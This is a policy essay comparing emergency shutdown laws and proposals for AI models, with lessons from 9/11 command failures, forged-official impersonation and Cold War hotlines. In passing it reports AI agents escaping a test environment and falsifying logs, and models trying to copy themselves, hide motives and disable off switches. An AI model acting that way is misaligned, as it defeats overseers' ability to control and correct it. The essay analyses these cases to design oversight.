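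### Short limits in Britain, endless renewals in the United States

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has tighter limits. Emergency regulations last at most 30 days, and they lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can make new regulations, but these need fresh approval. The Act requires no inquiry afterwards.

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency also lapses after a year, but the President alone can renew it by publishing a notice. Jimmy Carter declared one during the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and his successors renewed it annually for more than four decades. Congress is supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months, but has mostly ignored this duty. It could originally end an emergency by its own resolution, but since the Supreme Court ruled against such congressional vetoes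 in 1983, the President has been able to veto the resolution. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

The American experience is good evidence that an end date restrains little when the person holding the power can postpone it. The unused British Act is harder to learn from. In March 2020 ministers instead imposed a lockdown under a 1984 public health law, which gave them up to 28 days before they needed Parliament's approval. South Africa's government similarly avoided a constitutional state of emergency, which requires parliamentary votes, and managed the pandemic for two years under a disaster law that let a minister renew the measures every month.

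Strict limits can therefore push governments to use other laws with weaker limits. This could easily happen with an American shutdown law, since officials used export controls to force two Claude models offline in June 2026 without such a law, and could do so again. Congress would need to make the new law the only way to order an emergency shutdown, or officials might avoid its time limit by using another law.

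### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a stricter limit on emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which dealt with detention after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further extension would last two months and need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. The government would have to persuade a growing number of its opponents, which should be possible only if the danger is still obvious.

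Canada's House of Commons confirmed the emergency with 55% of the 336 votes cast. That would have been enough for Ackerman's first extension, but the government would have needed at least 17 more of those votes for the second.

David Cole, a legal scholar, replied in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that Ackerman trusted legislators too much and courts too little to protect people whom the majority fears. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that anyone could keep an emergency regime neatly separate from ordinary constitutional law. By contrast, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that legislatures and courts should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency, because it can act faster and knows more.

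Ackerman's proposal fits mass detention better than an AI shutdown. Under the 80% rule, just over a fifth of legislators could force the government to let a dangerous model back online. They might do so because the evidence was weak or because the developer employed many of their voters. Raising the standard of evidence at each renewal would be safer. Well-founded suspicion might justify the first three days, and tests by an independent team might justify the next two weeks. A longer shutdown would need a court's approval. The government would still have to prove its case, as Ackerman intended, but legislators wouldn't have to settle a technical question by vote.

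### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing a shutdown order, but the Secretary would not need their agreement. The bill would not require advice from anyone independent of the government.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

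- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

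Three of these do not require actual harm, so the Secretary could act early. But the fourth is broad enough to include an office assistant that deletes the wrong files while pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The power applies only to models developed with more than $100 million of computing, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from them the previous year. The cybersecurity agency CISA would update these definitions every year. Under the current definitions, the law would not cover a smaller company that gave away an equally dangerous model.

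The bill's exclusion for testing is odd, because the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began in a test. Anadolu Agency noted that the incident might not have activated the power. A government lawyer could answer that the exclusion didn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and officials would waste hours arguing over this. A clearer rule would end the exemption as soon as a system reached any computer outside the test.

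An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When CISA writes rules on what companies must be able to do, it must consider escalating measures, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to suspending it or shutting it down completely. Services that depend on the model might move to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure. But these duties concern the rules written in advance. An official issuing an order in a hurry would not have to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

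The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check, by inspection if necessary. This check is valuable because OpenAI needed ten days in July to find the last running version of its own models. Officials could impose daily fines of up to $20 million for defying an order, or up to $2 million for other violations, but only after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue would lose a year's income from its models in 25 days, while the largest developers could hold out much longer.

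A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. If officials lifted the order before the court ruled, the court might dismiss the case because there was nothing left to decide. Mosley heard the Canadian case long after the emergency had ended, but American courts have less freedom to hear such cases, despite an exception for short-lived disputes that are likely to recur.

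The bill has no end date for an order, no renewal procedure and no duty to lift an order once the danger is over, so an order could last indefinitely. The only required account of it is the Secretary's own report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order and the measures taken. The bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no independent investigation. Nonpublic information from companies would be exempt from freedom of information laws. A 14-day limit, renewable on fresh evidence, and a review by someone outside the department would bring the bill much closer to the Canadian model.

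The official record lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as introduced on 23 July 2026. Two weeks later Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, said that Congress needed to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). As of December it has not become law, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January unless both houses pass it first.

### California's proposal

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November, with advice from four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State officials could order a model offline if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. Unlike the federal bill, this would let them act before anything had happened. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill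 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a judge to suspend it. A judge might rule within days, far sooner than the Canadian courts did. But the judge would have to decide a technical dispute quickly, and a mistake could put a dangerous model back online. The judge would need advice from experts who worked for neither the state nor the developer.

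The report's plan for licensed independent testers might supply them. These testers would examine models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings. But testers can be captured too. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report suggests the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them, which would remove part of that pressure.

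Officials would have to withdraw an order once the imminent danger had passed. This is better than the federal bill, which has no rule for ending orders, but weaker than a fixed expiry date. Officials have a reason to keep an order too long, because they may be blamed for a disaster if they lift it too early, whereas an extra month mostly costs the company money. Under a fixed limit, someone would have to justify that extra month.

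Of the three AI proposals, only California's would require an investigation after each order. But the state's Office of Emergency Services would be a questionable choice of investigator. It helped develop the proposal and would probably help manage the emergency, so it might be reviewing its own work. The office could collect the practical lessons while a reviewer from outside the administration judged whether the order was justified.

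California does not have such a power today, because none of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The legislature would have to decide who signs an order, because the governor's summary gives the power only to "the state".

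### Amendments to Britain's cyber security bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding an AI shutdown power to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other members from several parties backed his clause, as did Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also called for emergency powers over AI. The government had not endorsed Sobel's clause, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

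The clause, published as UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations giving a secretary of state power to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security failure or breakdown in an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life. The trigger would cover human misuse as well as a model acting by itself, which avoids one of the American bill's gaps.

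The new clause would give the minister seven days to tell Parliament the reasons for a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House. It would not require a vote, and the shutdown would have no end date. Ministers can probably already close a data centre under the Civil Contingencies Act, but regulations made under that Act lapse unless both Houses approve them. In this respect, the new clause would give Parliament less control than existing law does.

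The clause would add preparation requirements that the older Act lacks. Data centres would need equipment for a safe shutdown, secure channels for receiving orders, and regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have to follow a "post-mortem" process and take steps to prevent a repeat. The post-mortem would examine what went wrong at the data centre, not whether the minister was right to close it. The right to apply to the High Court covers only cases where ministers enforce the rules directly, for example by closing premises. The court could then cancel the measures or order compensation. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would presumably have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

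MPs debated the bill on 16 June, with Sobel's clause among many amendments, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers as a "vital safety net", as ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported. His proposal suggests that the Commons had not accepted Sobel's clause. Neither amendment appears to have become law by December.

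A different set of amendments, proposed by the government, might do more in practice. These amendments, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's products if the use posed a risk to national security, even if the supplier was abroad. Ministers might use this power to order hospitals to stop using an American AI service, wherever its servers were. An accident with no hostile state behind it is less certain to count as a risk to national security.

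If ministers urgently extended this power to new kinds of organisation, their regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Days when Parliament is closed or adjourned for more than four days do not count, so a summer recess could extend the period by weeks. Anything ministers had already done under the regulations would remain valid even after the regulations lapsed, so an AI law should make the order itself expire, not just the regulations behind it.

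### The case against a kill switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a government power to switch off information technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if officials abused it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also doubts that officials could use it fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety, while Chinese developers remain outside the law's jurisdiction. The article also mentions a 2010 proposal for an emergency switch for the internet, which failed partly because critics feared it would threaten free speech.

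Supporters answer that the danger already exists and that there is no legal authority to deal with it. Lieu wants the government to have a clear process for shutting down rogue models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees developers can switch off their own systems (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network argues in the sponsors' press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust systems that their makers can stop.

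The critics have the stronger argument about misuse as the federal bill stands. A clear process protects companies only if it limits officials, and this bill lets an order continue indefinitely. The objection would be much weaker if orders expired and someone independent reviewed them. Having no law would not necessarily restrain officials more, since they might use whatever power was available.

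Thierer is probably also right that an order would often come too late. Semafor points out that advanced models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches. But that is a weaker objection to requiring companies to build and maintain a way to shut their models down, which could save time in an emergency even without an official order. So far, little evidence supports the prediction that such a rule would make companies less careful. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring regular drills and raising the standard as models improve.

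The table compares the existing emergency laws with the three AI proposals. "Sobel's clause" is his amendment to the British bill.

| Law or proposal | Decider | Trigger | Duration | Appeal | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies Act, Canada | Cabinet | National emergency that other laws cannot deal with, plus a security threat for public order | 30 days for public order; renewal needs both Houses | Federal Court | Inquiry, with report due within 360 days |
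| Civil Contingencies Act, UK | Ministers | Serious threat, urgent need and inadequate existing law | 30 days at most; lapses 7 days after reaching Parliament without approval | Judicial review | None required |
| National Emergencies Act, US | President | Not defined | One year; President can renew alone | Courts; Congress can vote to end it, subject to veto | None independent |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two others | One of four kinds of incident outside testing | No limit | Secretary, then federal appeals court | Secretary's report to Congress, no deadline |
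| California's proposal | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Until the imminent danger passes | Court, after the order takes effect | Investigation by the state's emergency office |
| Sobel's clause, UK | Secretary of state | AI-related network failure that poses a catastrophic risk | No limit | High Court, if ministers enforce directly | Minister's report within 7 days; post-mortem at the data centre |

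## Deciding with broken communications on 11 September 2001

A shutdown order under any of these laws would have no effect until it reached someone who could carry it out. On the morning of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners. The order never reached the pilots then circling Washington, but within half an hour Cheney believed they had obeyed it.

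Terrorists hijacked four airliners. Two hit the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 and 9:03, and a third hit the Pentagon at 9:37. The fourth, United 93, crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, reconstructed the government's response from tapes, logs and interviews. Its times are precise for the aircraft but less certain for decisions inside the White House, where notes were incomplete.

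### Three conference calls

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civil air traffic control, knew most about the hijackings. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, controllers were supposed to pass a warning up to FAA headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a military escort, and the command centre would seek approval from the Defense Secretary's office. Controllers in Boston skipped these steps and at 8:37 phoned the northeastern sector of NORAD, the North American air defence command. This gave the military nine minutes' notice of the first impact, the most it got for any of the four planes.

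Officials in Washington set up three separate conferences within about ten minutes. The FAA's began at about 9:20, but the Pentagon listened only now and then. Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser, started a White House video conference at 9:25. The FAA joined at 9:40, but for the first hour the conference included none of the defence staff who were managing the crisis. The Pentagon's own call began at 9:29. Its chair asked the FAA for an update, but nobody had connected the agency. Operators struggled with faulty equipment and missing secure phone numbers until 10:17, when an FAA official joined. He had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

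FAA headquarters had known about the hijacking of United 93 since 9:34. At 9:49 its national control centre asked whether to request fighters, and someone at headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never made the request. The news went from the FAA to the Secret Service, then to the White House, and reached the Pentagon's command centre at about 10:03. A single well-informed FAA official on the Pentagon's conference call could have given the military the news about half an hour sooner.

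### The shoot-down order

President George W. Bush had been visiting a school in Florida and took off in Air Force One at about 9:54. He and Cheney spoke in a series of short calls because the line to the White House shelter kept cutting off. For a time Bush could not reach Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had gone out to the Pentagon car park to help with the rescue. When they spoke, shortly after 10:00, they did not discuss shooting down airliners.

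| Time | What leaders heard or ordered | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The shelter hears of an aircraft heading for Washington | United 93 is about a minute from crashing |
| 10:10–10:15 | An aide says the plane is 80 miles away; Cheney authorises fighters to engage it | The plane has already crashed; NORAD's fighters over Washington are told not to shoot |
| 10:12–10:18 | The aide says 60 miles; Cheney repeats the authorisation | No such plane exists |
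| 10:18 | Cheney phones Bush, who confirms the order | NORAD's northeastern sector has not received it |
| 10:30–10:33 | The shelter hears of another hijacked plane 5 to 10 miles away; Cheney says to take it out | It is a medical helicopter |
| 10:31 | A NORAD general sends the authorisation to his staff | The northeastern sector reads it but does not pass it to the pilots |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells Rumsfeld that pilots have the order and have shot down "a couple of aircraft" | Those pilots have orders only to identify planes; they have shot down none |

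Bush and Cheney both remembered an earlier call in which Bush had approved shooting down hijacked airliners, but the 9/11 Commission found no written record of it. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had heard no discussion of the subject with the President, so he suggested that Cheney call Bush to confirm the order, which Cheney did at 10:18. That call settled who had authorised the order, but nobody made a similar call to find out whether the pilots had received it.

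The wording of the shootdown authorization also changed between the White House and NORAD. A White House officer told the Pentagon that pilots could engage a plane if they verified that it was hijacked. NORAD's message let pilots shoot down any suspect plane that did not respond. The sector's commanders were unsure how pilots should apply this, so they did not pass it on to them.

Meanwhile, a Secret Service agent with a phone at each ear was relaying instructions to a National Guard general at Andrews Air Force Base. The general sent up fighters from 10:42 and let the lead pilot decide whether to fire. Two groups of fighters were now over Washington under different rules, and neither Bush nor Cheney knew about the second group.

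Even a perfect chain of command below NORAD could not have stopped United 93, because the authorisation did not reach the sector until 10:31. The Commission estimates that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23.

### Old news and false alarms

Cheney gave his first authorisation to engage a plane at least seven minutes after that plane had crashed. The Secret Service was relying on FAA information that may have come from a display of the plane's projected path, which would have shown it still flying after the crash. If the aide had been able to add that the last sighting was about ten minutes old, somebody might have asked for a new one.

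Other reports were wrong from the start. At 9:21 the FAA told the sector that American 11, which had hit the North Tower 35 minutes earlier, was still flying towards Washington. The Commission never found the source of the mistake. Fighters took off from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to intercept the plane but flew out over the ocean, partly because their orders gave no target location. They were about 150 miles from the Pentagon when the third plane hit it. At 9:41 controllers guessed that Delta 1989 was hijacked too, because it resembled the first two planes and had left the same airport. It had not been hijacked, and it landed safely in Cleveland.

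The hesitation at the northeastern sector may have prevented the shooting down of an innocent aircraft. About 4,500 aircraft were landing wherever they could, and some of them must have looked suspicious to a pilot who had seen the Pentagon burning. The Langley pilots did not know that the threat came from airliners, and their leader thought it might be a Russian cruise missile.

### What later reforms changed

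The FAA has kept a permanent open line called the Domestic Events Network, which connects its control centres with the military and security agencies. NORAD, which had mostly watched for threats from abroad, gained access to radar covering the interior of the country. Both changes give the agencies a better chance of working from the same information. By the end of September 2001, Bush had also authorised two Air Force generals to order a shoot-down if there was no time to reach him or Rumsfeld. Later directives required federal agencies to plan for relocation and for passing authority to a successor. None of these reforms by itself lets a leader know whether an order has arrived or how old a report is.

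Plans for keeping leaders in contact also depend on practice. In February 2026 a funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security affected the office that keeps the President and department heads in touch during a catastrophe. El Nuevo Día's *“Significativamente limitada” la capacidad de FEMA de responder a una emergencia nacional* (2026), citing an internal email obtained by the Washington Post, reports that staff were on forced leave and some exercises and training had been postponed. The department replied that it still authorised training travel needed for national security. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same department would issue shutdown orders.

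Smaller exercises do go ahead. *LA District sharpens crisis response skills in continuity exercise* (DeDeaux, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles district of the Army Corps of Engineers rehearsed moving its command to Phoenix in March 2026. The organisers judged the exercise a success, but the objectives they list concern protocols, roles and plans. An exercise for an AI emergency should also test who obeys a forged order.

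### Forged officials

On 11 September the officials on the line were who they claimed to be. In June 2025 someone used an AI-generated imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress over Signal, according to a diplomatic cable described in TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) warns that impostors have posed as White House, cabinet and state officials since at least 2023, and that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. An earlier FBI warning said that many of the people targeted in spring 2025 were current or former senior officials.

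These impostors usually ask the target to move to a different, encrypted app almost immediately. In an AI crisis, a real official might make the same request because the normal network was unsafe. A body that uses an out-of-band channel should therefore agree on it beforehand and refuse any other channel a caller proposes during the emergency.

Video is not much safer. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of Deepfake Videos Impersonating IC3 Leadership* reports an FBI warning that scammers now use AI video in live calls to impersonate executives and officials. An Azerbaijani cybersecurity official quoted in Trend's *Deepfakes emerge as key tool in hybrid warfare* gives a second-hand account of a fraud in Singapore in May 2026. A businessman joined a Zoom meeting with what looked like the prime minister, the president, another minister and a central bank official, and the fraud cost at least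 4.9 million Singapore dollars. If the account is right, one forger may be able to fake several familiar people agreeing with one another on the same call.

An impostor may not need AI to pass as an official. Two Russian pranksters, one posing as a senior Ukrainian official, spent 17 minutes on a call with three of OpenAI's national security staff, according to Mint's *Russian pranksters trick 3 senior OpenAI officials in 17-minute call* (2026). The impostor kept his camera off. Two of the staff said they had met the real man, and a genuine Ukrainian official, also deceived, had helped arrange the introduction. A fake government call could fool a developer's staff in the same way, especially if a trusted colleague put it through.

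Complaints to the FBI about people impersonating government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Reports Surge in Government Impersonation Scams, $798M in Losses* (2026). Most of these impostors wanted money or access to accounts, so the figures show how easy impersonation has become but are much weaker evidence of how often people forge official orders. In a Mexican case closer to forging an order, police arrested a former state treasurer accused of imitating the voices of powerful people to obtain government jobs and contracts as well as cash, according to HotNews.ro's *Escrocherii realizate cu ajutorul AI de către un demnitar din Mexic*.

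### Channels, call-backs and code words

If an emergency decision body orders an agency or a developer to disconnect a network, it may also lose its own office phones, video calls and staff directory. It therefore needs a working out-of-band channel, one that does not depend on that network, before it gives the order. Satellite phones or radios could serve, but someone must pay for them, keep them charged and test them, and only a few people can use them at once. A printed list of names and numbers is just as important, since the Pentagon's operators in 2001 had a conference system and still could not find the FAA's secure numbers. *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA and its partners issued advice in September 2026 for service providers on communicating during outages. An AI body would need similar guidance that covers outages caused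 by its own orders.

The recipient of an order can authenticate it by hanging up and calling the sender back on a number from the printed list. The FBI recommends calling back on a number found independently of the message. Calling back takes a few minutes and fails if the sender is on a plane with a bad line, as Bush was. It can also fail if an attacker has taken over the sender's account. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes attackers doing this to prominent people.

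A code word takes seconds and works on a poor line. But members must agree on it in person, keep it off every computer and replace it after each use, and a tired minister may forget it. A code word might be enough for a brief restriction on one model, but a full shutdown justifies taking the extra minutes to call back as well.

Both methods establish who is speaking, but not whether the speaker is right. The order for pilots to engage the plane really did come from Cheney, but the plane had already crashed.

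### Confirming orders and dating reports

Read-back means that the recipient repeats an order so the sender can correct it. On 11 September, the northeastern sector acknowledged its order but did not repeat it. A supervisor read out the message and asked "Copy that?", and the controllers said they had, but they did not pass the order on. An emergency body should require the person who will carry out an order to repeat it in full. For an AI shutdown, that person is the developer's engineer, who would repeat which versions of the model to stop, where and for how long, and report again afterwards. A cloud company could then check that its machines had stopped running those versions.

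This might add five or ten minutes to each order and take engineers away from the work, but it reveals confusion early. If Cheney had insisted on hearing back from the pilots, the sector would have had to admit that it did not know how to apply his order.

Each report should likewise state who observed the fact, when, and whether they measured or estimated it. This takes almost no effort and would have helped with United 93. It would not have exposed the false report that American 11 was still in the air, because that required a second, independent source.

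A suspected AI system may also have falsified some of the logs, as agents did in the July 2026 breach. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not, however, see those agents succeed in altering the source records. A summary written by another AI model can also be wrong without any tampering. A technician should therefore check the summary's most important claims against the original log entries, and check those entries against records the system cannot write to, such as electricity meter readings or a cloud provider's traffic data. These checks could take an hour, so a body that has only minutes should limit itself to steps it can easily undo.

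### When nobody can reach the decider

Military orders normally go from the President to the Defense Secretary to the commander in the field. Cheney was not in that chain, although he was the most senior person in the shelter and, by his and Bush's account, was acting on the President's instructions. A fixed line of succession would specify who decides next if the decision-maker is unreachable.

An intermittent connection is harder to plan for than one that has failed completely, because the President and a deputy may give different orders minutes apart. One solution is for the deputy to take over after ten minutes of failed attempts on two channels, and to keep the authority to decide until the President expressly takes it back. The drawback is that someone with less democratic authority, and perhaps less information, may decide while the President is still trying to get through.

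Pre-delegation goes further by letting a subordinate act without finding any of them. The best argument for it from 11 September comes from air traffic control. At 9:25, while executives at FAA headquarters were still discussing whether to stop all take-offs, the agency's control centre ordered the stop. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every plane in the country to land. Nobody had given such an order before, and it worked. A person on duty at an AI developer or a government security centre may likewise understand the danger well before a minister does.

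The argument against standing permission to fire is that the people on duty also believed false reports about American 11, Delta 1989 and the helicopter, so a pilot might have killed a planeload of innocent passengers. Sliney's order to land all planes was safer to delegate because the planes could take off again.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the harm that immediate action would prevent if it is, and C the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting without waiting for the decider is worthwhile when

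p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that immediate action would prevent 20 units of harm if the alarm is real. Cutting one model off from the internet causes 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false, so it is justified when the alarm has at least a 5% chance of being real. A complete shutdown that also disables hospital services likewise causes 30 units, so it is justified only when that chance is at least 60%. If one alarm in five is real, the officer on duty should isolate the model but leave the full shutdown to the decider.

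If a forger adds twenty forged alarms for every real one, only one alarm in 25 (4%) is real, and even the mild step is no longer worthwhile. Good authentication would remove most of the forgeries and roughly restore the original odds. Without it, a body that delegates power also gives some of that power to anyone who can impersonate an engineer raising an alarm.

The delegated authority should therefore be narrow. After warnings from two independent sources, the officer on duty could isolate a named model for perhaps six hours, but would have to keep trying to reach the decider throughout. Any action that could endanger patients or cut off electricity should require approval from the decider or a named successor.

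A default action is what the operator does if no order arrives. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In an AI emergency, losing contact with the decision body is much weaker evidence of disaster, because the body may have ordered the network shut down. Anyone able to cut a cable could switch off the model if the default were automatic shutdown, and a rogue system could escape control by cutting the same cable if the default were to carry on as normal.

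When contact is lost, holding the last confirmed state is a reasonable compromise. Before disconnecting anything, the body would tell the operator when and on which channel to expect the next contact. If no contact came by then, the operator would keep existing restrictions, add no new ones, and send someone in person to find out what had happened. An escaped model could spread before the messenger returned, so the plan should also name a few servers that the operator may disconnect without waiting.

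## Crisis hotlines from the 1963 Moscow–Washington link to the US–China AI channel

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officials delivered a letter from Nikita Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. The embassy had to translate the letter, encipher it and send it in parts, and the last part reached the State Department at about 9 p.m. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, wrote in his memoirs that he could only hope the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

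Khrushchev avoided the delay by having Radio Moscow broadcast his next letters. But this made his demand about the American missiles in Turkey public, and a leader finds it much harder to quietly drop a public demand than a private one. Kennedy's Executive Committee was still working on an answer to his private offer when the demand was broadcast.

### What the 1963 agreement set up

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones because a leader can study a written message before answering and a translator can check it. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so either side could check a disputed meaning against the sender's exact words. The two countries exchanged teleprinters so that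 each could print the other's alphabet.

The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a back-up and let the operators coordinate their work. They needed the back-up in later years, when a Danish bulldozer and a Finnish farmer's plough each cut the cable. The operators enciphered messages with one-time tapes, which held a random key that they used once and destroyed. Each country made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret cipher methods to the other.

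Operators tested the link every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. They sent passages from literature and encyclopedias, chosen so that nobody could read a political hint into them. Each test showed that the machines worked and that an operator was alert at the other end.

The memorandum required each government to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its own head of government. It did not list the events that should prompt a message, and it set no deadline for a reply.

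### The Six-Day War and later upgrades

The Moscow–Washington link was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin's message reached the Pentagon just before eight in the morning. The link had been tested hourly for almost four years, but the tests had apparently not covered the last few kilometres to the President. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled discovering that the line ended at the Pentagon and telling his staff to extend it to the White House.

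Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. One of Johnson's is a good model for an AI incident. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Israel said the attack was a mistake. American aircraft took off towards the ship, and Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened, which carrier was sending the planes and that they were only going to investigate. He asked Kosygin to inform others who needed to know, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

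Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria. Johnson replied calmly and moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, where the Soviet navy would notice. The link gave both men a quick way to explain themselves, but neither wanted a war, so the episode is weak evidence that the link prevented one.

The governments agreed in 1971 to add two satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. They added fax machines in the 1980s and email over a dedicated computer network in 2008, but the link remained written.

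### Notification centres

A leaders' link may go unused for years, but the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in September 1987, were meant for everyday traffic. Duty officers staff the centres around the clock (the American one is in the State Department) and send notices that treaties require, such as those for a planned missile launch or the movement of a bomber. Each kind of notice has a set format, so an officer fills in the fields, the other side can translate them in minutes, and nobody has to decide whether sending one is a political gesture.

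The centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty between 2011 and early 2023, nearly six a day. Russia then suspended the treaty and stopped most of them, but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. A severe political dispute can therefore end most routine exchanges, though some continued through this one.

Frequent use of a hotline keeps staff in practice and exposes faults when the stakes are low. It also makes unusual messages easier to recognise, since the recipient knows what a normal one looks like. Officials can also send a notice without seeming to panic, which is harder on a line reserved for catastrophes.

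The centres are also the closest precedent for an AI channel because the two governments agreed in 2013 to use them for cyber incidents. They can deliver a warning quickly but can't make an adversary heed it. In October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used this arrangement to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. By then Russian intelligence had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails.

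### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. American officials phoned their Chinese contacts but got no answer, and the US ambassador waited about twelve hours for his first meeting. China held the crew for eleven days.

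The American and Chinese defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. In practice, one side requests a call and waits for the other to accept it. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call and his counterpart declined. China's defence ministry said that by using force the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

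American officials often attribute the silence to how Beijing makes decisions. A Chinese officer has little authority to discuss an incident until the party leadership has settled on a position, so he might pick up the phone and have nothing to say. This explanation fits the half-day delay in 2001 well, but it fits the 2023 refusal less well because the ministry publicly gave a different reason.

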